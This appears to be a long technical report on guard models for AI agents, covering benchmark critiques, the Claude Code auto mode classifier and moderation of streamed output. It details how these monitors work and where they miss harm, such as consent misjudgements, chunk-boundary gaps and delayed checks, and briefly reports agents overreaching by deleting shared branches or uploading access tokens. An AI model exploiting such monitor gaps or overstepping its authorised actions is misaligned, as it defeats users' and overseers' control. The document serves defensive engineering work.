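The yes-or-no results reported by Yen-Shan Chen and colleagues do not support their claim that general models consistently beat specialised guard models. Without definitions, the six guard models and 12 general models tested both averaged 53% balanced accuracy. With definitions, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5-7B did best, at 63% and 62%, but the three guard models tested beat most of the other general models. The highest scores came from the four-group test, for which the study gives no guard model results.

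The guard models in the study were also built mainly for chat. Pham and colleagues included AgentDoG, which was trained on agent records. It had the highest F1 on ATBench, at 71.1, compared with 66.5 for GPT-5.2, 61.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 7.3 for Llama Guard 3. This was a different task, because *ATBench* (2026) labels only completed trajectories as a whole. AgentDoG is weak at judging single steps. On another benchmark, where models judge whether an agent broke a written policy, GPT-5.2 scored 81.8 and AgentDoG scored 60.6. Training on the kind of record a guard model must judge seems to matter more than specialisation.

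### Malfunctions counted as unsafe

Seven of TraceSafe's 12 types are malfunctions, which chat guard models were not designed to catch. When given definitions, Llama Guard 3 recognised 38% of the injections and leaks but only 4% of the malfunctions. Granite Guardian recognised 53% and 13%, and gpt-oss-120b 90% and 55%. Counting only injections and leaks as unsafe raises balanced accuracy from 57% to 67% for Llama Guard 3, from 58% to 70% for Granite Guardian and from 63% to 74% for gpt-oss-120b.

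Some of the labels are also debatable. For five types, the published formulas change a tool's definition but not the agent's call. In one example, a user asks for the last lines of a file, and the agent calls the right tool with just the file's name. The altered tool list marks as outdated an optional parameter that the call does not use. GPT-5 mini judged the record safe, and the study counts this as a failure. In another example, the program removes the file name from a request to draft a document. The agent picks a sensible name, but the record counts as unsafe.

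The benchmark also labels any call to a tool with a planted instruction in its description as unsafe, even if the agent ignores the instruction. Under the AgentDojo rule in TS-Bench, a call is unsafe only if it serves the planted instruction. A guard model that had learned that rule would therefore be scored wrong here for marking calls that ignore the instruction as safe.

Developers can catch many of these problems without running a classifier on every call. They can check tool definitions for missing types, outdated versions and planted instructions when installing or updating a tool, and use ordinary validation to reject tool names that do not exist.

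### Does skill with structured data explain the scores?

The evidence that reading the records is the main obstacle comes from correlations, where 1 means that two scores rise together in a straight line and 0 means no linear relationship. Models' TraceSafe scores had a correlation of 0.79 with their scores on part of RAGTruth, a test of spotting false statements in text written from structured data. The correlation was 0.63 with a coding test and 0.05 with StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training).

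The correlations are based on at most 20 models, several from the same family. Even with 20 independent models, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.53 to 0.91 for the correlation of 0.79, and -0.40 to 0.48 for the correlation of 0.05 with jailbreak resistance. A moderate correlation with jailbreak resistance therefore remains possible.

The choice of tests also weakens the inference. StrongREJECT measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it recognises harm in someone else's actions, so a model could be easy to jailbreak and still be a good judge. The RAGTruth task does involve judging, and looking for statements that contradict the data is close to what several TraceSafe types require. Its high correlation may partly reflect skill at finding inconsistencies rather than parsing JSON.

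F1, the score used in these correlations, is also a poor measure because TraceSafe has roughly 12 unsafe records for each harmless one. A program that flagged every record as unsafe would get an F1 of about 96 in the yes-or-no tests.

Changing the format of a case while keeping its content gives more direct evidence of the format's effect. *ToolRosetta* (2026) did this with 4,826 steps from ASB, the benchmark that supplied part of TS-Guard's training data. When the calls appeared as shell commands, TS-Guard's false positive rate rose by 37.8 percentage points and its recall rose by 1.5 points. Gemini's verdicts hardly changed. A change of format alone can therefore cause errors, at least in a guard model trained on one layout, although here the added errors were false alarms rather than misses.

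*ToolRosetta* also removed the agent's written reasoning from AgentDojo steps. This lowered Claude's false positive rate by 3.2 points with no loss of recall, because the reasoning had repeated the planted instruction. It raised AgentDoG's false positive rate by 11.9 points. Some guard models evidently rely on the agent's reasoning as well as on the call.

Pham and colleagues raised the small Qwen guard model's ATBench score from 9.8 to 66.4 by training it on several formats with two added objectives, which reward the model for representing different versions of the same case alike and for stating its confidence accurately. Training on the same data without those objectives raised the score only to 46.7.

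Comparisons between models often mix differences in input format with differences in ability. In *RePolicy* (2026), general models receive each trajectory as JSON, while guard models that expect dialogue receive a transcript with the same information. The format of the instructions can also affect results. *PolicyGuard* found that writing a policy in prose instead of JSON raised accuracy by 6.1 points but also raised the false positive rate from 1.3% to 3.0%.

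Reading the format is therefore a real limit for some guard models. TraceSafe's correlations do not establish that it is the main one.

### Longer records

Average accuracy on TraceSafe stayed about level for records of up to 22,000 characters and rose for longer ones. Models also did better on records with 15 or more steps than on those with five. TraceSafe suggests that tool definitions take up most of a short record, while a longer one contains more of the agent's behaviour, which makes an odd step easier to spot.

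This may not conflict with the steep fall in recall on long texts in *LongGuard*. The altered call always comes last in a TraceSafe record, and the guard models in *LongGuard* did better at the end of a text than in the middle. The longer TraceSafe records also come from different tasks, which may be easier to judge. And since most of the records are unsafe, average accuracy would rise if models flagged longer records more often.

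### Mozilla.ai's test of faulty calls

In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested whether two small open models, FlowJudge and GLIDER, could recognise faulty tool calls. Both models grade text against any criteria a developer writes, but neither was built for tool calls. Mozilla.ai prompted them to check whether each call had enough parameters, suited the request and used a function on the tool list.

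The 13,054 cases came from HammerBench, a test of phone assistants. Precision in the table is the share of a model's positive verdicts that are correct.

| | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJudge | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| GLIDER | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| FlowJudge with three worked examples | 0.50 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.52 |

FlowJudge's scores also varied between runs. Across three runs with examples, agreement between pairs of runs was 0.26 or 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored one correct call 1, 2 and then 1 out of 2, and its explanation for the score of 2 began by stating that the call did not meet the criteria.

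The labels make the scores hard to interpret. Mozilla.ai counted a call as working only if HammerBench classed the case as "perfect" and the tool list contained a suitable tool. But *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses "perfect", "imperfect" and "external" to describe the user's request, not the call. An imperfect request leaves out details, so the recorded call has blank fields and arguably fails Mozilla.ai's criteria. An external request refers to information held elsewhere, such as a number plate in the user's notes. The recorded call can be complete and correct, but Mozilla.ai still labels it a malfunction.

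Wang and colleagues list 2,116 perfect, 3,240 imperfect and 1,175 external requests, although Mozilla.ai describes the categories as evenly split. Using each request both with and without a suitable tool would give 13,062 cases, almost exactly Mozilla.ai's total, and only about 16% would count as working calls. A model that labelled every call faulty would have a precision of 84%. The published figures are much lower, so they probably measure how well the models recognised working calls. FlowJudge's inconsistency is good evidence against relying on it, but the scores can't be used to work out how many faulty calls it would miss.

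Mozilla.ai tested ten prompt injection detectors on attacks planted in emails and tables. Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in emails but 2% of those in tables, while PIGuard caught 96% and 94%. The harmless examples were chat prompts, however, so the test does not show how often either detector would flag an ordinary email or table.

### Testing a guard model on the deployer's own tools

To run its own test of a guard model, the clinic would need many harmless calls. If the model flagged none of 90, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 300 wrongly blocked emails out of 10,000 a month. If it flagged none of 4,000, the upper limit would be below 0.1%. *SWE-BENIGN* is a set of that size, with real harmless tool calls from sessions with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The clinic would need a similar set of emails and bookings.

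To create unsafe calls, the clinic could use TraceSafe's method and change one thing in a correct record, such as the recipient or an attachment. The changes should produce breaches that the clinic fears, and a member of staff should confirm that each altered call would do harm. Including the original record also helps, because a guard model that flags both versions has not recognised the breach. The clinic should report recall separately for each kind of breach. It can leave out calls that the schema validator or fixed rules already reject.

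The clinic can then give the guard model the same pairs as JSON and as labelled lines, with and without the agent's reasoning, to find out whether the problem is reading or judgement. If the model catches a breach in one layout but misses it in another, the clinic can change the layout. If it misses the breach in every layout, it may lack necessary context, such as the patient's address on file, or be unable to judge that kind of harm. Running each case several times would reveal any inconsistency like that Mozilla.ai found in FlowJudge.

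According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores are comparable only if they use the same version of the data, labelling rules, metric, threshold policy and test software. If the clinic changes any of these when it tries a new guard model, it should also rerun the old model with the same changes.

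## The tool-call classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked for permission before most of these actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of the requests, and over time many stopped reading them closely. Auto mode, released in March 2026, has a classifier make most of these decisions instead. In August Anthropic made it the default on its individual and team plans, and it has since become the default for interactive sessions on nearly all other plans.

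Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch an agent that misunderstands a request or does more than the user intended. In one incident at the company, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In others, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster or tried to change the structure of a live database. Nobody had attacked the agent in these cases, but the classifier also has to block actions caused by prompt injection.

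### Actions that skip the classifier

Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order of the checks. The first step that applies settles the matter:

1. The user's or organisation's own rules allow a command, block it or require a person's approval.
2. Claude Code allows actions that only read data, and edits to files in the project folder.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

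Some exceptions make the first two steps stricter. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, but keeps narrow rules, such as one that allows only the project's tests. Edits to certain protected files go to the classifier even if a rule would allow them.

Skipping the classifier for ordinary edits saves time, and Anthropic points out that developers can review those edits in version control, the software that records each change to a project. This safeguard works only if someone reviews the changes before they take effect.

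### What the classifier receives

| Part of the session | Given to the classifier? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | Yes | They show what the user authorised |
| The agent's tool calls | Yes, except simple lookups | They show what the agent has done and is about to do |
| CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions | Yes | It can contain standing rules, such as a ban on overwriting shared history |
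| The agent's own prose | No | It could persuade the classifier to approve a bad call |
| Tool results | No | They could contain planted instructions |

An agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user approved it earlier. If the classifier read that sentence, it might accept a false claim. Without the sentence, the classifier has to look for the approval in the user's own messages.

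Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs tool results. Suppose a file contains instructions to send the project's passwords to a website. Sending them there is wrong whatever prompted it, so the classifier can block the call without reading the file. Without tool results, however, the classifier loses information about where a value came from. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

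The guard model TS-Guard, by contrast, receives the agent's reasoning and earlier tool results. When Anthropic included both, its classifier became worse at recognising overreaching actions. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

Claude Code now gives the classifier a few facts it would otherwise lack. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any. It collects this information itself, so the classifier does not depend on what the agent reports.

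The classifier does not read tool results, so a separate detector scans them for planted instructions. If the detector finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the result before the agent reads it, but does not withhold the result.

An agent can also delegate part of a task to a second agent, or subagent. The subagent's classifier would read the first agent's instructions as a user's messages, so any task would appear to be authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before delegation, while the user's real request is still available. It then checks the subagent's actions as they happen and reviews the whole record at the end. A flag at that stage adds a warning to the subagent's report.

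### Rules and consent

The classifier applies a long list of rules written in ordinary English. They cover actions such as destroying data, weakening security and running code downloaded from an untrusted source. Its prompt also describes which repositories, websites and storage the user trusts. By default, it trusts only the project folder and the online repositories already linked to it. Anthropic divides the rules into hard denials, soft denials and exceptions, which combine like this:

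```
a hard denial applies                            ->  block
a soft denial applies, with no exception
    and no specific request from the user        ->  block
otherwise                                        ->  allow
```

The built-in hard denial covers leaking data. Soft denials include force-pushing, which overwrites the history of a shared repository. The user can authorise a force-push by asking for it specifically, as in "force-push this branch", but a general request such as "clean up the repo" is not enough. The user can also forbid an action the rules would allow, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so it can miss that instruction if Claude Code has shortened a long conversation and dropped the message.

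Even a hard denial blocks an action only if the classifier recognises that the action falls under it. To be sure of blocking a particular command, an organisation has to use a fixed deny rule, which runs before the classifier.

### The two stages

The classifier in Anthropic's March design is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that checks each tool call in one or two stages. In the first stage, it outputs a single token, yes or no, without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. A call that passes this stage runs immediately.

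If the first stage flags the call, the same model receives the same text with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Its second answer is final. The two inputs are almost identical, so the server can reuse most of its processing from the first stage. Only flagged calls require the extra computation for reasoning.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. According to Anthropic, the reason in most sessions is now just the name of the rule. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues. Claude Code also denies a call when the classifier returns no usable verdict.

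### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents. The second contained 52 real actions in which an agent overreached, and the third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
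| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced wrongly blocked calls from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40. It also released 39 data leaks that the first stage had caught, which raised the number missed from 18 to 57 out of 1,000. It can't catch anything the first stage missed, because it never receives those calls.

The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the other two figures for the full system because it is based on about nine misses among 52 actions. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The increase from 6.6% to 17% amounts to only five or six of the 52 actions.

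The sample also leaves out overreaching that nobody noticed, because all 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The classifier may be better or worse at catching the unnoticed cases.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without mentioning a force-push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the prompt but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

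False positives are easier to tolerate because the agent can usually try another approach, but they add up over a session. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is doing useful work. The figure alone doesn't show that the classifier stopped anything dangerous, because false positives could produce the same result. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, independently of one another, a session with 25 checked calls, all harmless, has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

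Anthropic has since changed the rules and made Claude Sonnet 5 the default classifier, so the March rates describe an earlier version.

### Comparison with human reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the August decision mainly by comparing the classifier with people. By then, users were approving 97% of permission requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

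The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published counts also give the overlap:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so a similar reviewer checking the classifier's approvals would have added little. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

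This is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands when they have to approve a long series of requests. It is weaker evidence about developers protecting their own work, because the testers had nothing of their own at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier's main weakness in March was deciding whether a user had consented to a risky action. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier rejected in the study.

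Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful each session's actions were and how clearly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they are not the rate of harm across all use.

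Two outside companies tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and Apollo withheld others. The miss rate across the shared and withheld attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to the withheld attacks, where the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

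Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Even with permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Because the models themselves resisted nearly every attack, the classifier had almost nothing to catch. The result is therefore evidence for the safety of the whole system, but provides little evidence of how well the classifier works.

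### One model judging another

Backslash Security, which sells security products, accepts that the classifier is probably better than the people it replaces, but questions whether one AI model should guard another. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, objects that a model may judge the same action differently on different occasions. He prefers a sandbox, an isolated environment where fixed rules limit which files and network connections an agent can use. The agent and the classifier may also share blind spots, since both are usually Claude models.

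Anthropic designed the classifier so that it never receives the agent's prose, which therefore can't sway its decision. This would not help if both models misunderstood the same command.

Whether auto mode improves safety also depends on what it replaces. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic concedes that auto mode does not catch everything but argues that it leaves far less risk of prompt injection and data leaks than an average human reviewer does. Even with its March error rates, auto mode was a large improvement for users who had turned off permission checks altogether. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be less safe for someone who reads every request carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. One Gusto engineer quoted by Vorwerck switches out of auto mode for such work and checks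 each call manually.

A sandbox can run alongside the classifier and reliably block connections to unapproved websites. The classifier is better suited to judging whether a user who asked for a repository to be tidied also agreed to have its history deleted, which a sandbox can't determine.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) report independent tests of auto mode on tasks designed to be difficult to judge. In both, auto mode let through many harmful actions. The tests in *Shall We Approve?* used an OpenAI model as the classifier.

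## Buffering and releasing streamed output

Every application that streams prose must either hold text until a classifier has checked it, or show the text first and then stop or withdraw it if the check fails. Holding text causes a delay that a patient watching a reply appear on screen will notice. A similar delay matters little to a developer when Claude Code holds a shell command until its classifier has checked it.

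### Three release policies

```
hold the whole answer   collect tokens until the model stops
                        check the complete text
                        pass: show all of it
                        fail: show none of it

hold one chunk          collect 200 tokens
                        check them
                        pass: show them and start the next chunk
                        fail: end the stream

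release at once         show each token as it arrives and keep a copy
                        after 200 tokens, check the copy in the background
                        pass: carry on
                        fail: end the stream and withdraw the text
```

Holding the whole answer gives the classifier complete sentences, and no part of a blocked answer reaches the patient. This approach is the default in OpenAI's Guardrails library, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends it where compliance is critical. If a developer turns streaming on, the library releases text at once and runs its output checks in parallel, so a violation may appear briefly.

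*Hold-Then-Release Safety-Gated Streaming with Dual-Lane Classification and Abuse-Sample Harvesting* (Assuncao, 2026) describes a server that stores the pieces of an answer as the model generates them, checks the assembled answer and then replays the pieces at their original sizes. To the reader, this looks like an ordinary stream that starts late. No text from a blocked answer reaches the reader, but a harmful answer that the classifier misses does so in full. The design also lets the service keep answering when a safety component fails, so the protection depends on the classifier working.

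An application can also limit long delays to risky cases. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI may hold a streamed response while it runs extra checks on a user who may be violating its policies. If the response fails those checks, the user receives no tokens. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes similar delays for some requests on these subjects. Most users avoid the delay, but a harmful reply to an ordinary-looking question would still stream as usual.

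### Delay and exposure at 80 tokens a second

Suppose the clinic's model generates 80 tokens a second, each check takes 0.1 seconds, and a reply has 600 tokens, or about 450 words. Counting from when the model starts to write, the first text appears after:

```
hold the whole answer    600/80 + 0.1  =  7.6 seconds
hold 200-token chunks    200/80 + 0.1  =  2.6 seconds
release at once          1/80          =  0.01 seconds
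```

With immediate release, 200 tokens are already on the patient's screen when the first check begins. The model generates about 8 more during the check, so about 208 are visible before the stream can stop. The worst case is a harmful passage that starts at the beginning of the chunk. A harmful sentence at the end of the chunk would be visible for only slightly longer than the check takes.

The reply finishes at almost the same time under all three policies, because the model takes 7.5 seconds to write it. With chunks, the patient notices one pause at the start, because the next chunk is ready 2.5 seconds after the first. At about four words a second, 200 tokens take more than half a minute to read.

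Reading speed also limits exposure when text goes out early. After 2.6 seconds the patient has read perhaps ten words, so an interface that removes the text promptly can keep the patient from reading most of it. But copies may remain in a log or notification, and a voice assistant can't take back a sentence it has spoken.

The chunk size affects both numbers:

| Tokens in a chunk | Hold: wait for first text | Release at once: tokens shown before a stop | Checks for a 600-token reply |
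|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7 s | 58 | 12 |
| 128 | 1.7 s | 136 | 5 |
| 200 | 2.6 s | 208 | 3 |
| 300 | 3.9 s | 308 | 2 |

Small chunks appear to reduce delay and exposure, but they give the classifier less context. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting false statements, and warns that chunks of 128 tokens may miss violations spread over several chunks.

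The checks also have to keep up with the model. Amazon Bedrock's agents check output every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). That is about 12 tokens, which the example model writes in 0.16 seconds. If each check took 0.2 seconds and the checks ran one after another, held text would fall further behind with every chunk and be more than four seconds late by the end of a 5,000-character answer. For streamed code, AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* recommends an interval of 1,000 characters, which reduces the checks on such an answer from 100 to 5.

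### Bedrock, Azure and NeMo Guardrails

The three products offer a similar choice but have different defaults.

| | Default when streaming | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Hold chunks until checked | Release at once, check in the background |
| Azure OpenAI | Hold chunks until checked | Release at once, check in the background |
| NeMo Guardrails | Release each chunk, then check it | Hold chunks until checked |

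AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Bedrock guardrails, synchronous and asynchronous. In synchronous mode, the guardrail scans every chunk before the user receives it. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends chunks immediately, and the guardrail blocks later ones once it finds a problem. AWS gives no figure for how far the scan can lag behind the text.

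Bedrock can't mask sensitive information in asynchronous mode, because it would have to replace details such as phone numbers with placeholders before sending the text. A clinic whose assistant quotes from patient records would therefore need synchronous mode if it relied on masking.

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models, also holds text by default and releases it in chunks. Its alternative, the Asynchronous Filter, sends tokens immediately. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees that this filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters, or roughly 160 words of English. At 80 tokens a second, that is about three seconds of output. Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, which would include the clinic's, and the asynchronous option for uses such as internal development tools.

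Developers can end up with the weaker setting while trying to fix a display problem. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for the popular code library AI SDK, covers text that arrives slowly and in large blocks. It includes a fix reported by some users, which is to switch to the Asynchronous Filter. The text then flows smoothly because Azure no longer checks it before sending it. Checking late can also have legal consequences, since Microsoft warns that its copyright protection for customers might not cover protected material flagged after release.

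NeMo Guardrails checks the complete answer when streaming is off. When a developer turns streaming on for output checks, the library checks the answer in chunks of 200 tokens and carries 50 tokens of context into each later check. By default, `stream_first` is true, so the user receives each chunk before the check runs. For safer streaming, NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* suggests setting `stream_first` to false and using chunks of 300 tokens with 75 tokens of context.

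NVIDIA describes the default in two ways that imply different delays. The *Stream Smarter and Safer* post describes tokens going to the user as the model generates them, while the configuration page shows the library collecting a full chunk before sending any of it. If the configuration page is right, the patient in the example waits 2.5 seconds with the default and 2.6 seconds with the safer setting, so releasing text before checking it would save only a tenth of a second and still expose the patient to 200 unchecked tokens. A developer can check which description is right by timing the first token.

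### Passages that cross a chunk edge

Suppose the assistant writes "You can stop taking your tablets as soon as you feel better", and the classifier checks it in two separate chunks, split after "your". The first chunk is an unfinished sentence, and the second, "tablets as soon as you feel better", gives no medical instruction. Both could pass, although the whole sentence is dangerous advice.

Carried context prevents this by repeating the end of one chunk in the next check, as F5's overlapping chunks do. With NeMo's default sizes, the checks cover:

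```
check 1    tokens   1 to 200
check 2    tokens 151 to 400    (151 to 200 for the second time)
check 3    tokens 351 to 600    (351 to 400 for the second time)
```

The second check now includes the whole sentence about the tablets. The user does not receive the repeated tokens twice.

Carrying over 50 tokens ensures that at least one check contains the whole of any passage up to 51 tokens long. A longer passage may still be split so that no check contains all of it. If a harmful 100-token passage is equally likely to start anywhere in a chunk, it will be split about a quarter of the time, compared with about half without carried context. These figures are not miss rates, because the classifier may still recognise a long passage from part of it.

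Carried context helps the classifier recognise the sentence, but the application can't retrieve text it has already sent. Even if the application holds each chunk until it has been checked, the patient receives "You can stop taking your" after the first check passes, and the second check blocks only the rest. NVIDIA promises that users never see blocked content when `stream_first` is false. This is true of the new tokens in a blocked chunk, but users may already have seen the beginning of a harmful passage in the previous chunk.

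An application could close most of this gap by holding back the last 50 tokens of each chunk until the next check. In the example, it would release tokens 1 to 150 after the first check and tokens 151 to 350 after the second. The first text would still arrive after 2.6 seconds.

Developers who write their own chunking code can easily leave out the overlap between chunks. AWS's sample code for checking streamed output splits it into batches of 1,000 characters with no overlap, so a password that crosses a boundary would reach the guardrail in two pieces.

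### After a late stop

Cutting off a stream partway can leave the reader with a worse message than the full reply. If a false alarm stops the stream after "You can stop taking your tablets", the patient never reads that Dr Lindqvist has to confirm it first. The clinic's interface should remove the whole reply, or at least the unfinished sentence, and tell the patient how to reach a member of staff.

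The interface has to do this itself, because the server can't delete text from the patient's screen. The products differ in the information they supply for this.

Azure sends annotation messages between the pieces of text. Each gives the range of characters that a result covers and a `check_offset`, the position up to which moderation is complete. An application could use these positions to show unchecked text in grey or to find the part it needs to remove. They count from the start of the prompt, not the reply. In Microsoft's example, the user's question has 14 characters but the first annotated stretch of the reply starts at position 44, so subtracting the question's length would give the wrong position.

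In another of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics of a song, and the filter for protected material stops the stream with an annotation covering positions 65 to 1,056. By then the user may have received almost 1,000 characters of the lyrics, in line with Microsoft's stated limit.

NeMo puts an error object into the stream when a check fails and leaves the application to handle it. Anthropic's interface ends the stream with the stop reason "refusal". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that the refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that monitors only errors will miss it. The application also has to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal before continuing, or the model's later replies will be refusals too.

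### Holding a tool call until it is complete

Streamed tool arguments are easier to hold. Partway through a confirmation to Ms Okafor, the application might have this much of the call:

```
{"recipient": "m.okafor@example.org", "subject": "Your appoi
```

The application can't run `send_message` until the model finishes writing the call, so it has to wait even if it runs no safety checks. A 100-token call takes the model 1.25 seconds to write, and holding it afterwards for a check delays the email by only another 0.1 seconds.

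Anthropic advises applications to parse the collected fragments when the event that closes the block arrives. The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for building agents, runs a tool only after the whole message is complete, according to the documented event order. This is safer than running each call as soon as its block ends, because a classifier could stop the stream during a second call after the application had already carried out the first.

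The application should also check why the stream ended. In OpenAI's format, a finish reason of `tool_calls` means the model called a tool, and `content_filter` means OpenAI's filters removed some content. If the reason is `content_filter`, the application should discard any tool call it has collected.

Text that a model writes before a tool call can reach the user while the application holds the call. For example, the model may write "I'm sending your confirmation now" before it starts the call. If the classifier then blocks the email, Ms Okafor has already read that the clinic is sending it. The application needs to correct that message or hold it until the classifier allows the call.

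### Checking fields as they arrive

Some interfaces let an application check a field before the model has finished writing the call. Google's Vertex AI labels each fragment with the path of its field, such as `$.attachments[0]`, and a flag showing whether more of the value will follow, according to Google Cloud's reference pages. By default, Anthropic's server completes and validates each value before sending it, so the application can tell that a message's recipient field is complete while the model is still writing the body.

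An early check can stop a call. If the recipient is on a list of forbidden addresses, the application can end the stream and avoid generating the body. But the application can't approve a call early, because a later field may change what the earlier ones mean. In the email to the taxi firm, the recipient and subject were acceptable until the body mentioned epilepsy.

Anthropic's validation covers only the format of the JSON, so a finished value still needs a classifier.

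### Long arguments on display

Some tools write documents, and a user may want to watch the text appear. Suppose a doctor at the clinic asks the assistant for a referral letter. The assistant calls a `write_letter` tool, and the interface shows the letter in a side panel as the model fills in the `text` argument. At 80 tokens a second, a 1,000-token letter takes 12.5 seconds to write. If the server held the text until it was complete, the panel would stay empty all that time.

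Anthropic's faster option, which streams arguments without validating them, suits this case. According to Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming*, developers turn it on separately for each tool with the `eager_input_streaming` setting. The clinic could use it for `write_letter` and leave it off for `send_message`.

The letter is now both a tool argument and a stream of prose, so it needs two kinds of check:

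1. The application decodes as much of the `text` value as it has, using a parser that accepts incomplete JSON. It keeps back any unfinished escape at the end, such as a single backslash.
2. It applies one of the three release policies to the decoded text before or while the panel shows it.
3. When the value is complete, the application parses the whole call, validates it against the schema and checks all the fields together.
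4. Only then does it save or send the letter.

The last check is necessary even if every chunk passed, because the chunks did not include the letter's recipient. For coding agents, AWS recommends a full check at the same point, just before the agent writes a file. It advises skipping checks on the model's intermediate reasoning because that text has not yet reached anyone or changed anything. That argument does not apply to a letter on display, which has already reached its reader.

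Immediate release is easier to justify for the doctor's letter than for the patient's chat. The doctor knows the letter is a draft and will read it before sending it, while a patient may act on the first sentence. The clinic could stream drafts to staff while the classifier runs in the background, and hold each chunk of a reply to a patient until the classifier has checked it.

A displayed letter may also come from a call that can't run, because the model reached its length limit halfway through or the finished string isn't valid JSON. For invalid JSON, Anthropic suggests returning the raw string to the model inside a small object marked as an error, so it can try again. The panel would still show a letter that looks finished or nearly finished, so the interface should tell the doctor that the clinic's system has not saved it.

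## Classifiers trained on unfinished text

When an application checks a reply in chunks, the classifier has to judge the beginning of an answer without the end. Most classifiers learned from complete answers, each with one label for the whole. Suppose the training data contains these two replies:

```
harmless   You can stop taking your tablets once Dr Lindqvist has confirmed it.
harmful    You can stop taking your tablets as soon as you feel better.
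```

Both replies begin with the same six words, so the classifier can't learn from either reply's label how to score those words alone. Giving every partial version of an answer the full answer's label doesn't help, because the same six words would then be labelled harmless in one example and harmful in the other. In *Predict, Don't React* (2026), Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues point out that this would even mark openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever the full answer is unsafe.

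Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *From Judgment to Interference* by training ordinary classifiers on complete answers, then running them on partial answers, with a new verdict after every token. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmless and harmful answers.

| Classifier | Macro F1, complete answers | Macro F1, partial answers | Harmless answers flagged, complete | Harmless answers flagged, partial |
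|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 96.4 | 93.2 | 3.1% | 9.3% |
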